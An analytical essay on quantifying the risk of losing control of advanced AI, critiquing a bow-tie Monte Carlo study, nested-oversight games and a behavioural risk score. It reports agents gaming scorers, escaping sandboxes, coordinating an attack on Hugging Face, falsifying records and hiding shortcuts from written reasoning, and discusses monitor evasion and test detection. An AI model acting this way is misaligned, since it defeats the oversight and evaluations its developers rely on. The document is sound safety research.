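Google's *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes how this measure can go wrong. In one training run, Google accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to the model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Training had rewarded the model for leaving shortcuts out of its reasoning, which is easier than giving them up. A developer who counted only the shortcuts in the written reasoning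 would have recorded a large improvement.

Developers tend to train a model against whatever they measure about its goals, and the measure can then stop reflecting what they wanted to know. Code and network tests have this problem less, since counting a defect doesn't make it harder to find. Google's account covers one accidental run, so developers can't use it to estimate how large the effect usually is. But it does show that a falling rate of visible misbehaviour doesn't by itself justify a lower estimate for the goal component.

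### How many trials a small risk needs

Suppose a developer does settle on a unit, runs *n* trials and sees no failures. The true failure rate could still be above zero, and statisticians have a quick way to work out how far above. If the rate is *p* and the trials are independent, the chance of *n* trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. The upper limit, at 95% confidence, is the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

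(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

Under the rule of three, a developer who sees no failures in n trials can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n. The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. After 300 trials without a failure, the developer can be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. Showing that it is below one in a million takes about three million trials. If each trial lasts an hour and the developer runs 1,000 at a time, testing takes about four months. One failure during testing raises the requirement to about 4.7 million trials.

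Today's largest published tests are far too small to establish a very low failure rate. OpenAI's safety overview for GPT-6 Astra describes a simulation with more than 54,000 tasks. Even if a test of that size produced no failures, the upper limit on the failure rate would be about 1 in 18,000 per task. An AI that performs a million tasks a day could still fail about 55 times a day.

With only a few trials, the limits are very wide. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 attempts, but at the same level of confidence this shows only that its true success rate on that network is above 78%.

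The rule also assumes that the tester notices every failure. If the tester notices only one in ten, the upper limit becomes 30/n, and three million trials can show only that the risk is below one in 100,000. The Google run suggests that the share of failures a tester notices can fall during training while the number of trials stays the same.

The hardest condition to meet is that the trials must be representative of the situation being estimated. A pilot who has made a thousand landings in calm weather has learned little about landing in a storm. Tests on today's models differ from the escape of a superintelligence in at least three ways.

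A weak model may stay contained only because it lacks the ability to escape, so even a million failures by GPT-5.6 Sol on Zero Energy would have given no warning about GPT-6 Astra.

A capable model may also behave differently if it works out that it is being tested. Volkswagen's diesel cars passed emissions tests for years because their software detected the test conditions and cut emissions only then. Volkswagen's engineers wrote that software deliberately, but an AI could learn to do something similar in training if good behaviour earns a reward only when someone is checking.

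Finally, a superintelligence in real use would have opportunities that nobody can safely offer in a trial, such as control over much of a company's computing. A fully realistic trial would have to make a real escape possible, so the first failure would be the event that the test was meant to prevent. A developer can still test in safer conditions, but the rule of three doesn't show that the results carry over to real use, so the developer has to give separate reasons for thinking they do.

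### One break-in and three components

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI published a technical report on the incident and a shorter account, *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, published its *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) on the same day. These documents make it possible to check whether a real event divides into code errors, security breaches and wrong goals.

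OpenAI was measuring how well several models could attack software. Each agent worked in a sandbox, an isolated computer that was supposed to have no internet access and no contact with other agents. Some of the tasks were impossible, and agents that got stuck began looking for ways to cheat. METR found that about 1,200 agents exchanged messages with one another and that about 700 of them later joined the attack on Hugging Face.

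Parts of the incident seem to fit each of the three components well. The agents exploited flaws in a software service, which were code errors. They escaped their sandboxes and got into two companies' systems, which was a security breach. They were trying to get a passing score rather than do the tasks as OpenAI intended, which was a wrong goal. Including the other contributing causes makes the incident harder to sort into these components.

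| Contributing cause | Code error | Security breach | Wrong goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unknown flaws in a software service | Yes | Yes | No |
| Training that rewarded some cheating | Arguably | No | Yes |
| Monitors that weren't running on these tests | No | Yes | No |
| Tasks that nobody could solve | Arguably | No | Arguably |
| Staff who let a test continue after an alert | No | Arguably | No |

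The flaws in the software service count as both code errors and security breaches, because they were mistakes in the code and the agents used them to get out. A developer who estimated the two risks separately and then added the estimates would count these flaws twice.

The impossible tasks don't clearly fit any of the three categories. Of the 898 tasks, 198 (22%) had never been solved by any OpenAI model, yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with one another. The flaw was in a set of test questions, which a developer might not consider part of the system. The staff decision is just as hard to classify, because it didn't come from the code, the defences or the model's training. In late June, a security alert led OpenAI's staff to unusual activity in an earlier run of the same evaluation, and they decided that they didn't need to stop it.

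The causes also influenced one another. According to OpenAI, the main model behind the attack was in training at a time when agents had already found unintended ways to reach the internet and leave each other messages. Complex cheating became more common over one of the training runs that contributed to the model, and some of it earned a reward. Gaps in security may therefore have helped create the wrong goal, which then led agents to search for new gaps. METR's investigation didn't cover training, so OpenAI is the only source for what happened there.

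The risk from wrong goals also depends on the safeguards. After the incident, OpenAI built a test of how readily a model attacks the systems around it, and found that this tendency could fall more than 100-fold when the model ran with the instructions and software that customers' versions use. If a developer measures the tendency with those protections in place and then multiplies it by the chance that the same protections fail, the result counts their benefit twice.

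Even the simplest rate depends on the denominator. About 58% of the agents that exchanged messages joined the attack, but OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents in these tests, so at most about 3.5% of all agents joined. Some agents read the messages and refused to take part because they considered the attack unethical. Agents in the same tests thus responded to the same messages in opposite ways, which makes it hard to treat "the model has the wrong goal" as simply true or false.

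The two investigations also describe the motive differently. OpenAI says that looking up solutions online was a main cause of the incident. METR concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked, because they already had a way to produce the answers and wrongly expected the scorer to check how they had found them. The explanations overlap, since OpenAI also mentions the scorer, but a developer counting "attempts to steal answers" would get different totals from them.

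The evidence is also limited. METR's investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely heavily on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, to read more than a thousand very long records. In about 7% of the records they evaluated, the agents had inserted small falsifications to mislead the scorer, a problem engineers don't face when they count pump failures.

A developer could ignore all this and enter the incident as one failure in one year. But one event in a year is statistically compatible with a long-run average anywhere from one every 40 years to more than five a year. The rate would also be for a different event from a superintelligence escaping, since OpenAI regained control within days and none of the models was a superintelligence.

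OpenAI's report warns that agents can combine weaknesses into routes that "may not be apparent when individual weaknesses are assessed separately". A fault tree drawn before July 2026 would probably have left out unsolvable tasks and agents that pool their discoveries.

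## What does a full calculation by addition look like, and does it hold up?

*Monte Carlo Probabilistic Assessment of Loss of Human Control Over Advanced AI*, posted in June 2026, carries out a full calculation of this kind. It estimates a 12.8% chance that humans lose control of advanced AI by 2070, with a 90% interval from 11.3% to 14.4%. No single company could adopt this figure, because it covers every developer in the world and doesn't assume that anyone builds a superintelligence. But the study publishes all its inputs, so anyone can redo the sum and see how changing an assumption affects the result.

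### The bow tie and the sum

The study starts from a bow-tie diagram. At the center is the loss of control, which risk analysts call the top event. Six threats on the left lead to it and six consequences on the right follow from it, with barriers along each path. *Risk assessment at AGI companies* (2023) describes bow-tie diagrams as simple and quick to draw, but prone to over-simplification and more likely to record what people already know than to produce new knowledge.

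To get numbers from the diagram, the study treats the left side as a fault tree and the right side as an event tree. A fault tree traces an accident back to its causes, and an event tree works forwards from an event, branching each time a safeguard succeeds or fails. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026), a 1975 US study of reactor safety was the first to use both on a large scale.

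Each threat has a probability of arising by 2070, and each barrier has a probability of failure on demand. The study multiplies these probabilities along each path and adds the six results.

| Threat | Chance it arises | Barrier failure rates | Contribution (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runaway self-improvement | 15% | 60%, 40%, 45% | 1.62 |
| Power-seeking | 18% | 50%, 55%, 40% | 1.98 |
| Pretending to share human goals | 20% | 60%, 50%, 45% | 2.70 |
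| Goals that can no longer be corrected | 12% | 55%, 50%, 45% | 1.49 |
| Subverted off-switches | 14% | 65%, 60%, 40% | 2.18 |
| Malicious misuse | 10% | 45%, 55% | 2.48 |

In the first row, for example, the barriers are a sandbox, limits on computing power and techniques for aligning very capable AI. All three fail 10.8% of the time (0.60 × 0.40 × 0.45), and 15% of 10.8% is 1.62%. The six paths add up to about 12.4%.

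The published 12.8% is the median total from 1,000 runs of a Monte Carlo simulation. Each run draws a random value for each of the 23 inputs on the left side (6 threats and 17 barriers) and adds up the total. The researchers gave each input a lowest, most likely and highest value, and used a triangular distribution, which peaks at the most likely value and falls in a straight line to zero at either end. The sandbox's failure rate, for example, runs from 50% to 70% with its peak at 60%, so about three draws in four land between 55% and 65%. Across the runs, 90% of the totals lay between 11.3% and 14.4%. The median is slightly above 12.4% because four of the threats have ranges that extend further above the most likely value than below it.

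### Changing one assumption at a time

The results below are recalculated from the study's published inputs and don't appear in the study. Each row changes one thing and leaves the rest at their most likely values.

| Change | Chance of losing control |
|---|---|
| None | 12.4% |
| The six paths are independent, not mutually exclusive | 11.8% |
| The six paths overlap as much as possible | 2.7% |
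| Misuse is left out | 10.0% |
| Kill switches always fail once off-switches are subverted | 13.9% |
| Every input takes its lowest value | 4.3% |
| Every input takes its highest value | 30.1% |
| The barriers on each path fail together as often as possible | 37.7% |

If the paths are independent, adding them overstates the total only slightly, giving 12.4% instead of 11.8%. But the study also treats the threats as mutually exclusive, meaning that at most one can arise. That is hard to believe, because an AI might pretend to share human goals in order to gain power. It also conflicts with the inputs, because the highest values for the six threats add up to 128%, and the probabilities of mutually exclusive events cannot total more than 100%. The simulation would draw values that exceed this limit in nearly one run in ten.

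The misuse path, which accounts for a fifth of the total, is meant to cover people weaponising an AI that does what they want. Under most definitions this isn't a loss of control, because the AI is still obeying someone, and the study elsewhere excludes misuse without loss of control.

The off-switch path has a different problem. The threat is that an AI has subverted the mechanisms for shutting it down, and one barrier against this is a set of redundant kill switches. The study gives the kill switches a 60% chance of failing, without accounting for the AI having already subverted other shutdown mechanisms. The calculation should use the chance that they fail given that it has, which is probably much higher. Setting it to 100% adds about 1.5 points.

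Multiplying the barriers' failure probabilities assumes that they fail independently, and this matters far more than any of the above. If the three barriers on the first path fail together as often as possible, all three fail 40% of the time, the failure rate of the most reliable one, instead of 10.8%. If the same holds on every path, the chance of losing control is 37.7%, three times the study's figure. At the other extreme, at least one barrier on each path might hold every time, which would make the total zero. So even if all 23 inputs were exactly right, the chance of losing control could be anywhere from 0% to 37.7%, depending on how the barrier failures are related.

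The true probability is probably somewhere between these extremes, and there is good reason to expect it to be above 12.4%. Two of the barriers on the third path are the tools for inspecting an AI's goals and the training meant to keep it correctable, and an AI that can hide its goals from the tools is also more likely to get through the training. The study warns that assuming independent barriers may underestimate correlated failures.

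### Why the interval is so narrow

The lowest inputs give 4.3% and the highest give 30.1%, yet the published interval is only 3.1 points wide. The interval is this narrow because each input is drawn separately, which assumes that errors in the estimates are independent, so that an underestimate for one barrier doesn't make an underestimate for another more likely. This is a different assumption from the one made in multiplying the failure rates, which is that the barriers themselves fail independently.

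High and low random draws tend to offset each other, which is why the total of 23 dice is nearly always close to the middle. All 23 inputs land in the upper half of their ranges in only about 1 run in 8 million, so a simulation of 1,000 runs will almost certainly not include such a case.

But that case is plausible. If experts underestimate how capable AI will be in 2050, they have probably set the failure rates for sandboxes, monitoring and off-switches all too low. The study describes its uncertainty as epistemic, which *Methods for Uncertainty Representation in Risk Management* (2026) defines as uncertainty that comes from incomplete knowledge and not from intrinsic randomness. A single gap in knowledge can affect many estimates. Iskandar notes that inputs can be dependent simply because they share data or expert judgments, and the study cites one report, Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking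 AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), in support of 11 of its 23 inputs.

The published 90% interval assumes that the errors in the inputs are unrelated. If the inputs were instead all too low or too high together, so that when one is at the 95th percentile of its range they all are, the same triangular ranges would give a 90% interval from 6.4% to 23.5%, more than five times as wide. Perfectly correlated errors are as extreme an assumption as unrelated ones, and nobody knows which is closer to the truth. The published interval is therefore falsely precise, because readers will take it for the range in which the true probability probably lies.

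The simulation draws a separate value for each of the 17 barrier positions, even where the inputs should be identical. Those positions contain only 11 different barriers, because limits on computing power and alignment techniques each appear on three paths, and international governance and interpretability (tools for inspecting what an AI is computing) each appear on two. In a single run, the same alignment techniques might fail 38% of the time against one threat and 52% against another. Some difference is reasonable, since a technique can work better against some threats than others, but the study gives the same range and much the same justification each time. A recalculation that draws each shared barrier once per run widens the interval by about a fifth, so this is a smaller problem than treating all the other errors as unrelated.

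Running the simulation a million times would show more exactly what the chosen ranges imply, but it would add no new information about AI. The researchers ran the model in Excel and confirmed it in Python, which guards against arithmetic errors but not against a wrong assumption built into both versions.

The study attributes the narrow interval to "model consistency" and contrasts it favourably with the much wider ranges that experts give. The slightly longer upper tail of the results comes from multiplying uncertain numbers and from the input ranges that extend further up than down. The study suggests that this tail reflects the possibility of correlated failures, but the simulation doesn't include any.

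Other attempts to quantify the risk have produced wider ranges. Carlsmith's estimate of catastrophe varied from about 1% to 40% when he used low or high values at every step, and he warned that drawing the values at random narrows the range and misses some correlations. A model by TD_Pilditch, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives a 5.32% chance, plus or minus 3.42 points, of an existential event caused by loss of control if somebody has built human-level AI by 2070. The bow-tie study uses a different condition and event, so the central figures aren't comparable, but the margin in TD_Pilditch's model is 64% of the estimate, against about 12% in the bow-tie study.

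### A severity of 1.85 out of 10

The right side of the bow tie estimates how bad a loss of control would be. The study scores the six consequences for severity, from 7 for social and economic breakdown to 10 for human disempowerment or extinction. It reports an expected severity of 1.85 on a scale of 1 to 10, "conditional on the top event", and concludes that safeguards would limit the harm in most cases.

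The formula doesn't produce a conditional figure. For each consequence, it multiplies the chance of losing control by the failure rates of the barriers that are supposed to limit the damage, and then by the severity score. Adding up the six results gives

0.128 × (1.80 + 1.93 + 1.80 + 3.51 + 2.28 + 2.75) ≈ 0.128 × 14.1 ≈ 1.8

which is close to the published 1.85. The 0.128 at the front means that the score already includes the 87% of futures in which humans never lose control and the severity is zero. To find the severity *given* a loss of control, the 0.128 has to come out again, which leaves about 14. That is above the top of the scale.

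An average can't be higher than the highest possible score, so something else must be wrong too. The formula adds the consequences' scores as if only one consequence could happen, but their chances after a loss of control add up to 162%. A loss of control therefore leads to 1.6 consequences on average, and dividing the total by 1.6 gives an average score of 8.7 for each consequence that occurs. None of the consequences scores below 7, and if they are independent, there is about an 85% chance that at least one follows a loss of control. On the study's own inputs, losing control therefore usually ends very badly. The 1.85 is low mainly because losing control is fairly unlikely in the model.

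The interval for severity, from 1.75 to 1.96, doesn't fit the formula either. Its width is about 11% of its central value, compared with about 24% for the chance of losing control. Multiplying one uncertain number by another that varies independently can't make the result proportionally more certain. The simulation may have multiplied by a fixed 12.8% instead of a new draw each time.

### Where the inputs come from

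The study takes its inputs from books, papers, expert surveys and websites, and an appendix gives a reason for each input. For 12 of the 23 on the left side, the appendix states that there is "no direct quote" for the figure, which the researchers inferred from a more general passage.

The 60% failure rate for sandboxes is one of these. It comes from accounts of a role-playing game in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, played an AI and tried to talk a human guard into letting it out. He succeeded on many occasions but not all. A few conversations between people are weak evidence about how well software can contain a superintelligence, and it isn't clear why "many but not all" should mean 50% to 70% rather than 30% or 90%.

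Other inputs are figures that appear in the cited source but measure something else. The study cites Carlsmith for a 65% rate at which power-seeking AIs resist shutdown. In his report, 65% is the chance that building powerful planning AIs becomes feasible by 2070, and also the chance that misaligned ones do great damage if several earlier steps have happened. The study also uses his 40% to help justify a 45% failure rate for alignment techniques, but that 40% is the chance that safe systems are much harder to build than unsafe but attractive ones, not how often alignment techniques fail.

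The study also omits a condition on the third path. According to its notes, the chance that an AI pretends to share human goals is about 20% to 40% *if* it is misaligned, but the study uses 20% as the overall chance. If the chance of misalignment were 50%, for example, the overall chance would be 10% to 20%.

Some of the figures are hard to trace. The study credits several barrier failure rates, and expert estimates of 10% to 80% for loss of control, to Gladstone AI, a company that wrote an action plan for the US State Department. Its reference list links to the executive summary of that plan, *Defense in Depth* (Harris, Harris and Beall, 2024), but the summary contains no percentages. The full plan may contain them, but the study doesn't link to it. The summary does define loss of control, and the study quotes that definition among its reasons for the 15% chance of runaway self-improvement.

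The study also cites a report from RAND, a policy research organisation, as saying that AIs would get past physical controls about 65% of the time and that monitoring detects about half of deceptions. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the RAND project, says in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that it tried to find out whether AI *could* cause extinction through nuclear weapons, engineered diseases or climate change. His team didn't ask whether an AI would try, and doubted that probability forecasts were much use to policymakers. A project like that seems unlikely to have produced a failure rate for physical controls.

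Finally, some inputs come from experts' estimates of the overall risk, which is close to what the study is trying to calculate. The philosopher Toby Ord puts the chance of an existential catastrophe from unaligned AI at 1 in 10, and the study uses this figure to support its estimates of both the chance of runaway self-improvement and the failure rate of alignment techniques. It also cites an AI Impacts survey of AI researchers, whose median estimate of the risk of extinction was 5%, and reasons that this "implies" an 18% chance of power-seeking. It then compares its 12.8% result with estimates from Ord, Carlsmith and AI Impacts, and counts the agreement as support. This is partly circular, because the study had already used estimates from Ord and AI Impacts as inputs.

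The comparison also mixes different events. Ord, Carlsmith and AI Impacts estimated the chance of extinction or a similarly permanent catastrophe, while 12.8% is the chance of losing control, which people might survive and reverse. The study's inputs imply a chance of about 2.9% for its worst consequence, which is human marginalisation, disempowerment or extinction (12.8% × 0.70 × 0.65 × 0.50). That is well below Ord's 10%, so the agreement depends partly on using the 12.8% figure for the comparison.

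### What the exercise achieves

The researchers disclose most of the main weaknesses. They state that they assume independent barriers and mutually exclusive threats, call their estimates subjective and highly uncertain, and leave out other existential risks from AI. They describe the study as, to their knowledge, the first public, fully quantified assessment of this risk to use a bow tie in this way. Because they published every input and formula, a critic can pick out any number and show how much the answer depends on it, which isn't possible when an expert only says "about 10%".

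The study's most useful result may be its sensitivity analysis, which sets one group of inputs at a time to its lowest or highest values. The chances that the six threats arise have the largest effect, moving the total between about 8.2% and 17.9%. Alignment techniques have the next largest, changing the total by about a tenth in either direction, followed by international governance, off-switches and access controls.

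This ranking depends on how the researchers grouped the inputs. They moved all six threats together but the barriers only a few at a time. A recalculation that moves all 17 barriers together changes the total from 6.6% to 20.8%, a larger change than the threats produce. The study also left some barriers out of the ranking, including limits on computing power, even though those limits appear on three of the six paths.

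The next table recalculates the percentage by which the total risk would fall if each group of barriers had its lowest failure rate. The first column of results comes from multiplying the barriers' failure rates, as the study does, and the second assumes that the barriers fail together as often as possible.

| Barrier | Independent failures | Failures together |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on computing power (not ranked by the study) | 11.6% | 12.5% |
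| Alignment techniques | 10.4% | 10.5% |
| Interpretability and monitoring (not ranked by the study) | 6.7% | 4.2% |
| International governance | 6.5% | 0% |
| Off-switches | 5.2% | 0% |
| Access controls | 4.4% | 2.7% |

Better governance and better off-switches have no effect in the second column, because a more reliable barrier on the same path already determines how often all the barriers fail together. A government using the study to decide where to spend money would therefore need to know how the failures are related, even if it cared only about the ranking and ignored the 12.8%.

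Limits on computing power rank first and alignment techniques second in both columns, so their ranking doesn't depend on which of the two extremes is used, but it does depend on the inputs. Limits on computing power rank first partly because the study gives them a 40% failure rate, the lowest of any barrier, and this is another figure without a direct quote. Such limits would also need global enforcement, which the study's own notes describe as unlikely.

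## Can tests of AI systems supply the probability?

Experiments could replace some of the guesswork in the bow-tie study's inputs. Researchers can set AI systems against their overseers, count how often control fails, and calculate a risk from the counts. Two teams have tried something like this. One had language models play oversight games against each other, and the other gave models 29 tests and multiplied the results into a single score.

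### Games between overseers and stronger AIs

Engels and colleagues studied scalable oversight, in which weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. They had 14 language models play four games, sometimes as the overseer and sometimes as the opponent trying to defeat the overseer. In Mafia, five villagers try to identify the sixth player, who is secretly eliminating them. In Debate, two models argue for opposite answers to a question and a judge picks one. In Backdoor Code, one model hides a malicious function in a program and another inspects the program. Wargames, described earlier, simulates an escape from a fictional company.

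The researchers used the results to give each model two Elo ratings per game, one for each role. If the overseer's rating is E_G and the opponent's is E_H, the overseer's chance of winning is

p = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Equal ratings give 50%, and an overseer 200 points behind should win 24% of the time.

To predict results for more capable models, the researchers compared these ratings with each model's general ability, measured by its rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They expected skill at a game to stay flat among models too weak to play it, then rise in a straight line with general ability, and level off once extra ability stops helping, as it does in noughts and crosses. Results in a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

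The slopes of the lines differed a good deal across the four oversight games. In Mafia, more capable models played better in both roles, but they gained more as overseers. In Debate and Wargames, only the overseers clearly improved. In Backdoor Code, the opponents improved much faster than the overseers. Engels and colleagues conclude that developers should look for forms of oversight where the overseer starts with an advantage and gains more from extra ability than its opponent.

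### Overseeing in steps

A weak overseer may do better by not facing the strongest AI directly. A trusted model can check a slightly stronger one, which becomes the trusted overseer of a model that is stronger again, and so on. Engels and colleagues call this nested scalable oversight. It works only if every step succeeds, so they multiply the overseer's chances of winning at each step:

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

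With more steps, each overseer faces a smaller gap, but there are more chances to fail. Suppose a game favours neither side, and ratings in both roles rise point for point with general ability. An overseer facing a model 400 points stronger succeeds 9.1% of the time in one step. With two steps of 200 points, each step succeeds 24% of the time and both succeed 5.8% of the time. With four steps of 100 points, all four succeed 1.7% of the time.

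If the game gives overseers a 400-point advantage, so that they beat equally capable opponents 10 times in 11, one step succeeds 50% of the time. With two steps, each succeeds 76% of the time and both succeed 58% of the time, while three steps all succeed 56% of the time. Intermediate steps therefore help only when the overseer's advantage is large enough.

For each of their own games, the researchers tried between 1 and 20 steps and kept the best result. The table gives the outcome when the final AI is 400 points stronger than the first overseer. The failure column is 100% minus the success rate.

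| Game | Oversight succeeds | Oversight fails | Role that gains more from ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | 13.5% | 86.5% | Overseer |
| Debate | 51.7% | 48.3% | Overseer |
| Backdoor Code | 10.0% | 90.0% | Opponent |
| Wargames | 9.4% | 90.6% | Overseer |

Debate has a much higher success rate than the other three games mostly because a judge who guesses at random is right half the time, whereas a player acting at random in the other games almost never wins. As the gap grows, Debate's success rate settles near 50%, while the other rates can fall towards zero. Debate's 51.7% is only slightly better than guessing, so comparing it with 9.4% does not show that debate is more than five times as reliable.

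Multiplying the steps' success rates also assumes that success at one step doesn't change the chance of success at the next. Engels and colleagues warn that real steps may depend on one another, which could make errors worse or better. If two steps each succeed 76% of the time, the chance that both succeed is 58% if they are independent, but could be anywhere from 52% to 76% if they aren't. When every step has to succeed, shared blind spots would make the product too pessimistic, the opposite of their effect on a set of barriers, because failures that happen together spoil fewer attempts.

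### What the games leave out

The games are also much simpler than real oversight. The researchers told the models to act as adversaries, and a model that does so may behave differently from one that resists control without being told to. They would have preferred to train models to be adversarial, but couldn't do that with the many models that developers keep private. They left out Claude 3.5 Haiku because it kept refusing to play Wargames.

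In Wargames, the test that sounds closest to a real escape, a language model narrates the story and judges the outcome, and its own tendencies affect the story. In 12% of the transcripts, the scientist whom the AI tries to manipulate was called Dr Anya Sharma, apparently a character from a chatbot website. More capable models were no better at escaping, even after the researchers changed the rules to try to make ability matter. A superintelligence would be dangerous largely because of its greater ability, which Wargames seems unable to detect.

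Backdoor Code has a similar limit. More capable models more often wrote malicious code that worked, but the working code was no harder for overseers to spot. The improvement came from programming skill rather than better deception, so the trend might be quite different for an AI good at both. The method in Debate relies on the two debaters really opposing each other, and the researchers note that advanced AIs might instead cooperate to fool the judge.

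These limits affect the percentages more than the comparisons between games. Some kinds of oversight plausibly favour the overseer while others don't, and a developer choosing between two methods could learn something from their slopes. A percentage for a real system is much harder to get, because the game has to match the real task in difficulty as well as in kind.

### The Compton constant and the control half-life

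Engels and colleagues define the Compton constant as the probability that a superintelligence escapes human control in one instance of nested oversight. It therefore equals one minus the overseers' combined chance of success, although the paper is worded as if that chance of success were itself the estimate. They don't calculate the constant for a superintelligence, but they suggest that later researchers could estimate it by applying the same method to more realistic tests.

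If each instance has a risk *p* and one comes round every τ years, the control half-life, when the chance of still being in control has fallen to 50%, is

t½ = τ × ln(0.5) / ln(1 − p)

If a 10% risk arises once a year, the half-life is 0.693/0.105, or about 6.6 years. At once every two years, the half-life doubles to 13.2 years. Engels and colleagues point out that good policy and design might reduce both the number of occasions and the risk on each.

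The formula treats *p* as constant, which is unlikely if each new system is more capable than the last. At a constant risk of 10% a year, the chance of still being in control falls to 50% in about 6.6 years. If the risk is instead 10% in the first year, 20% in the second and 30% in the third, that chance falls to about 50% in three years. If the risk starts at 10% and halves every year because oversight keeps improving, the chance never falls below about 81%. All three cases start with a Compton constant of 10%, so a company that published only that figure would leave out most of what matters over a decade.

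### Where the 90% comes from

Tegmark wrote the paper with three of his students. According to PC Gamer's *AI experts are calling for safety calculations akin to Compton's A-bomb tests*, he wants several companies to agree on a method for calculating the constant and apply it, so that their results create political pressure on everyone to comply. He describes the constant as "the probability that we will lose control over it", without limiting it to a single instance of oversight. If there are many instances, the probability of losing control in any of them can be very different from the probability for one.

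PC Gamer also reports that Tegmark carried out calculations similar to Compton's and found a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI could pose a threat to humanity. The article gives no formula, inputs or period. The analysis by Engels and colleagues doesn't produce a 90% chance of losing control of a superintelligence. Its nearest figures are the failure rates for a 400-point gap, which are 90.0% in Backdoor Code and 90.6% in Wargames, but 86.5% and 48.3% in the other two games. Neither the article nor the paper connects any of these figures with Tegmark's.

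In a post on X on 30 April 2025, Tegmark also put his "P(doom)", the chance that AI causes an existential catastrophe, above 90%. Such a catastrophe is a different event from losing control, although he may think one would lead to the other. His figure is best read as a credence. The experiments may have influenced it, but nobody can recalculate it the way they can recalculate the bow-tie study's 12.8%.

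The figure is also hard to interpret without a unit. If 90% is a Compton constant in the paper's sense, control would probably fail on the first occasion. But a risk of 10% a year also accumulates to about 90% over 22 years. A government might respond to those two situations very differently.

To get a figure for superintelligence from the games, someone would have to choose a game, decide how large the gap is, and assume that the straight lines continue that far. The 14 models had Chatbot Arena ratings from 1103 to 1377, so no two were more than 274 points apart. The percentages in the table are for a gap of 400 points, so even they come from extending the lines beyond the pairs that played. The researchers also assumed that neither side's skill would plateau. If overseers stop improving before their opponents do, the published success rates are too high.

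Nobody knows how many Chatbot Arena points would separate a superintelligence from today's models, and the ratings may not be able to measure the gap, because they depend on which answers people prefer. If people can't tell a superintelligence's answers from a weaker system's very good ones, the two systems will get similar ratings even if their abilities to escape differ greatly.

Tegmark doesn't seem to think companies should go ahead as soon as they have calculated a probability. In a later debate hosted by the podcaster Liron Shapira, he was introduced as favouring a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and a consensus that it will be safe and controllable.

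### One score from three factors

In *A Behavioural Framework for Predicting and Understanding Loss of Control*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test the AI itself instead of matching it against an overseer. They borrow the criminological idea that people do harm when motive, ability and weak control occur together. Their three factors for AI are misaligned motive, harm-enabling capability and monitoring evasion. They divide these into 13 aspects, which they measure with 29 tasks.

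| Factor | Aspects | What one of the tasks measures |
|---|---|---|
| Misaligned motive | Curiosity, self-preservation, power-seeking, favouring AI over people, telling users what they want to hear | How often the model picks an AI over an equally competent person |
| Harm-enabling capability | Acting autonomously, hacking, knowledge relevant to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm | How many real software problems the model can fix |
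| Monitoring evasion | Awareness of its situation, hiding its abilities, deception, persuasion, sabotage | Whether the model can tell that something is monitoring it |

Each task gives a result between 0 and 1, where a higher number means more risk. The researchers average the tasks to get a score for each aspect, then average the aspects to get the three factor scores *M*, *C* and *E*. The overall score is

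M × C × E

The factor scores are multiplied, so a model with scores of 0.4, 0.6 and 0.45 would have an overall score of 0.108. A low score on any one factor keeps the overall score low. Huang and colleagues argue that a model with harmful motives and strong abilities is still controllable if it is bad at evading its monitors.

Some of the score's components are debatable. One of the two curiosity tasks counts how often a model asks for more information when a question is ambiguous. Most users would welcome that, but here it raises the score for misaligned motive. The risk score also counts skill at fixing software problems, which developers want, so it can rise simply because a model has become more useful.

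The team tested 13 models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and the overall scores ranged from 0.06 to 0.17. Switching on extended reasoning raised the motive scores of three of Alibaba's Qwen models by 18% to 33%, so the score depends on a model's settings as well as on the model itself.

Capability alone didn't determine the ranking. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro had similar capability scores, but Gemini 3 Pro had a much stronger tendency to act against its monitors and failed more often in simulations. Most models were good at recognising when they were being monitored. The models averaged 0.71 for awareness of their situation, but only 0.18 for hiding abilities and 0.21 for sabotage. A list of component risks that counted evasion as just another skill would leave out the difference between noticing a monitor and acting against it.

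### How well the score predicts failures

To test whether the score predicts anything, Huang and colleagues built 20 scenarios with 20 variations each, or 400 cases. In each case, an AI agent works in an isolated environment while another model, GPT-4.1, monitors it. The case counts as a failure only if the agent carries out a specified harmful action and the monitor misses it.

Across the 13 models, the correlation between the overall score and the average failure rate was 0.84. A correlation of 1 would mean that the points lie on a straight rising line, and 0 would mean no linear relationship. This is a strong result, but 13 is a small number of models. A standard way to estimate the uncertainty is to convert the correlation *r* to a scale on which its errors are roughly symmetrical:

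z = ½ ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)) = 1.22

The 95% range on this scale is 1.22 ± 1.96/√(13 − 3), or 0.60 to 1.84, which converts back to plausible correlations from 0.54 to 0.95. The square of a correlation is the share of the variation that a straight line accounts for, so the score might account for as little as 29% of the differences between models or as much as 90%.

Even this range assumes that the 13 models provide independent evidence. Five of them are Qwen models, which probably share training methods and weaknesses. Counting those five as one model would leave nine and widen the range to about 0.40 to 0.97. This adjustment is crude because the five aren't identical, but it suggests that the original range is too narrow.

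The researchers also tested whether the score could predict which scenarios would cause trouble for which models, using only the aspects that mattered in each scenario. Over the 260 combinations of model and scenario, the correlation was 0.57, which accounts for about a third of the variation. The score is therefore better at predicting which models fail more often overall than at predicting where a particular model will fail. A company deciding whether to use an agent for one job would need the second kind of prediction.

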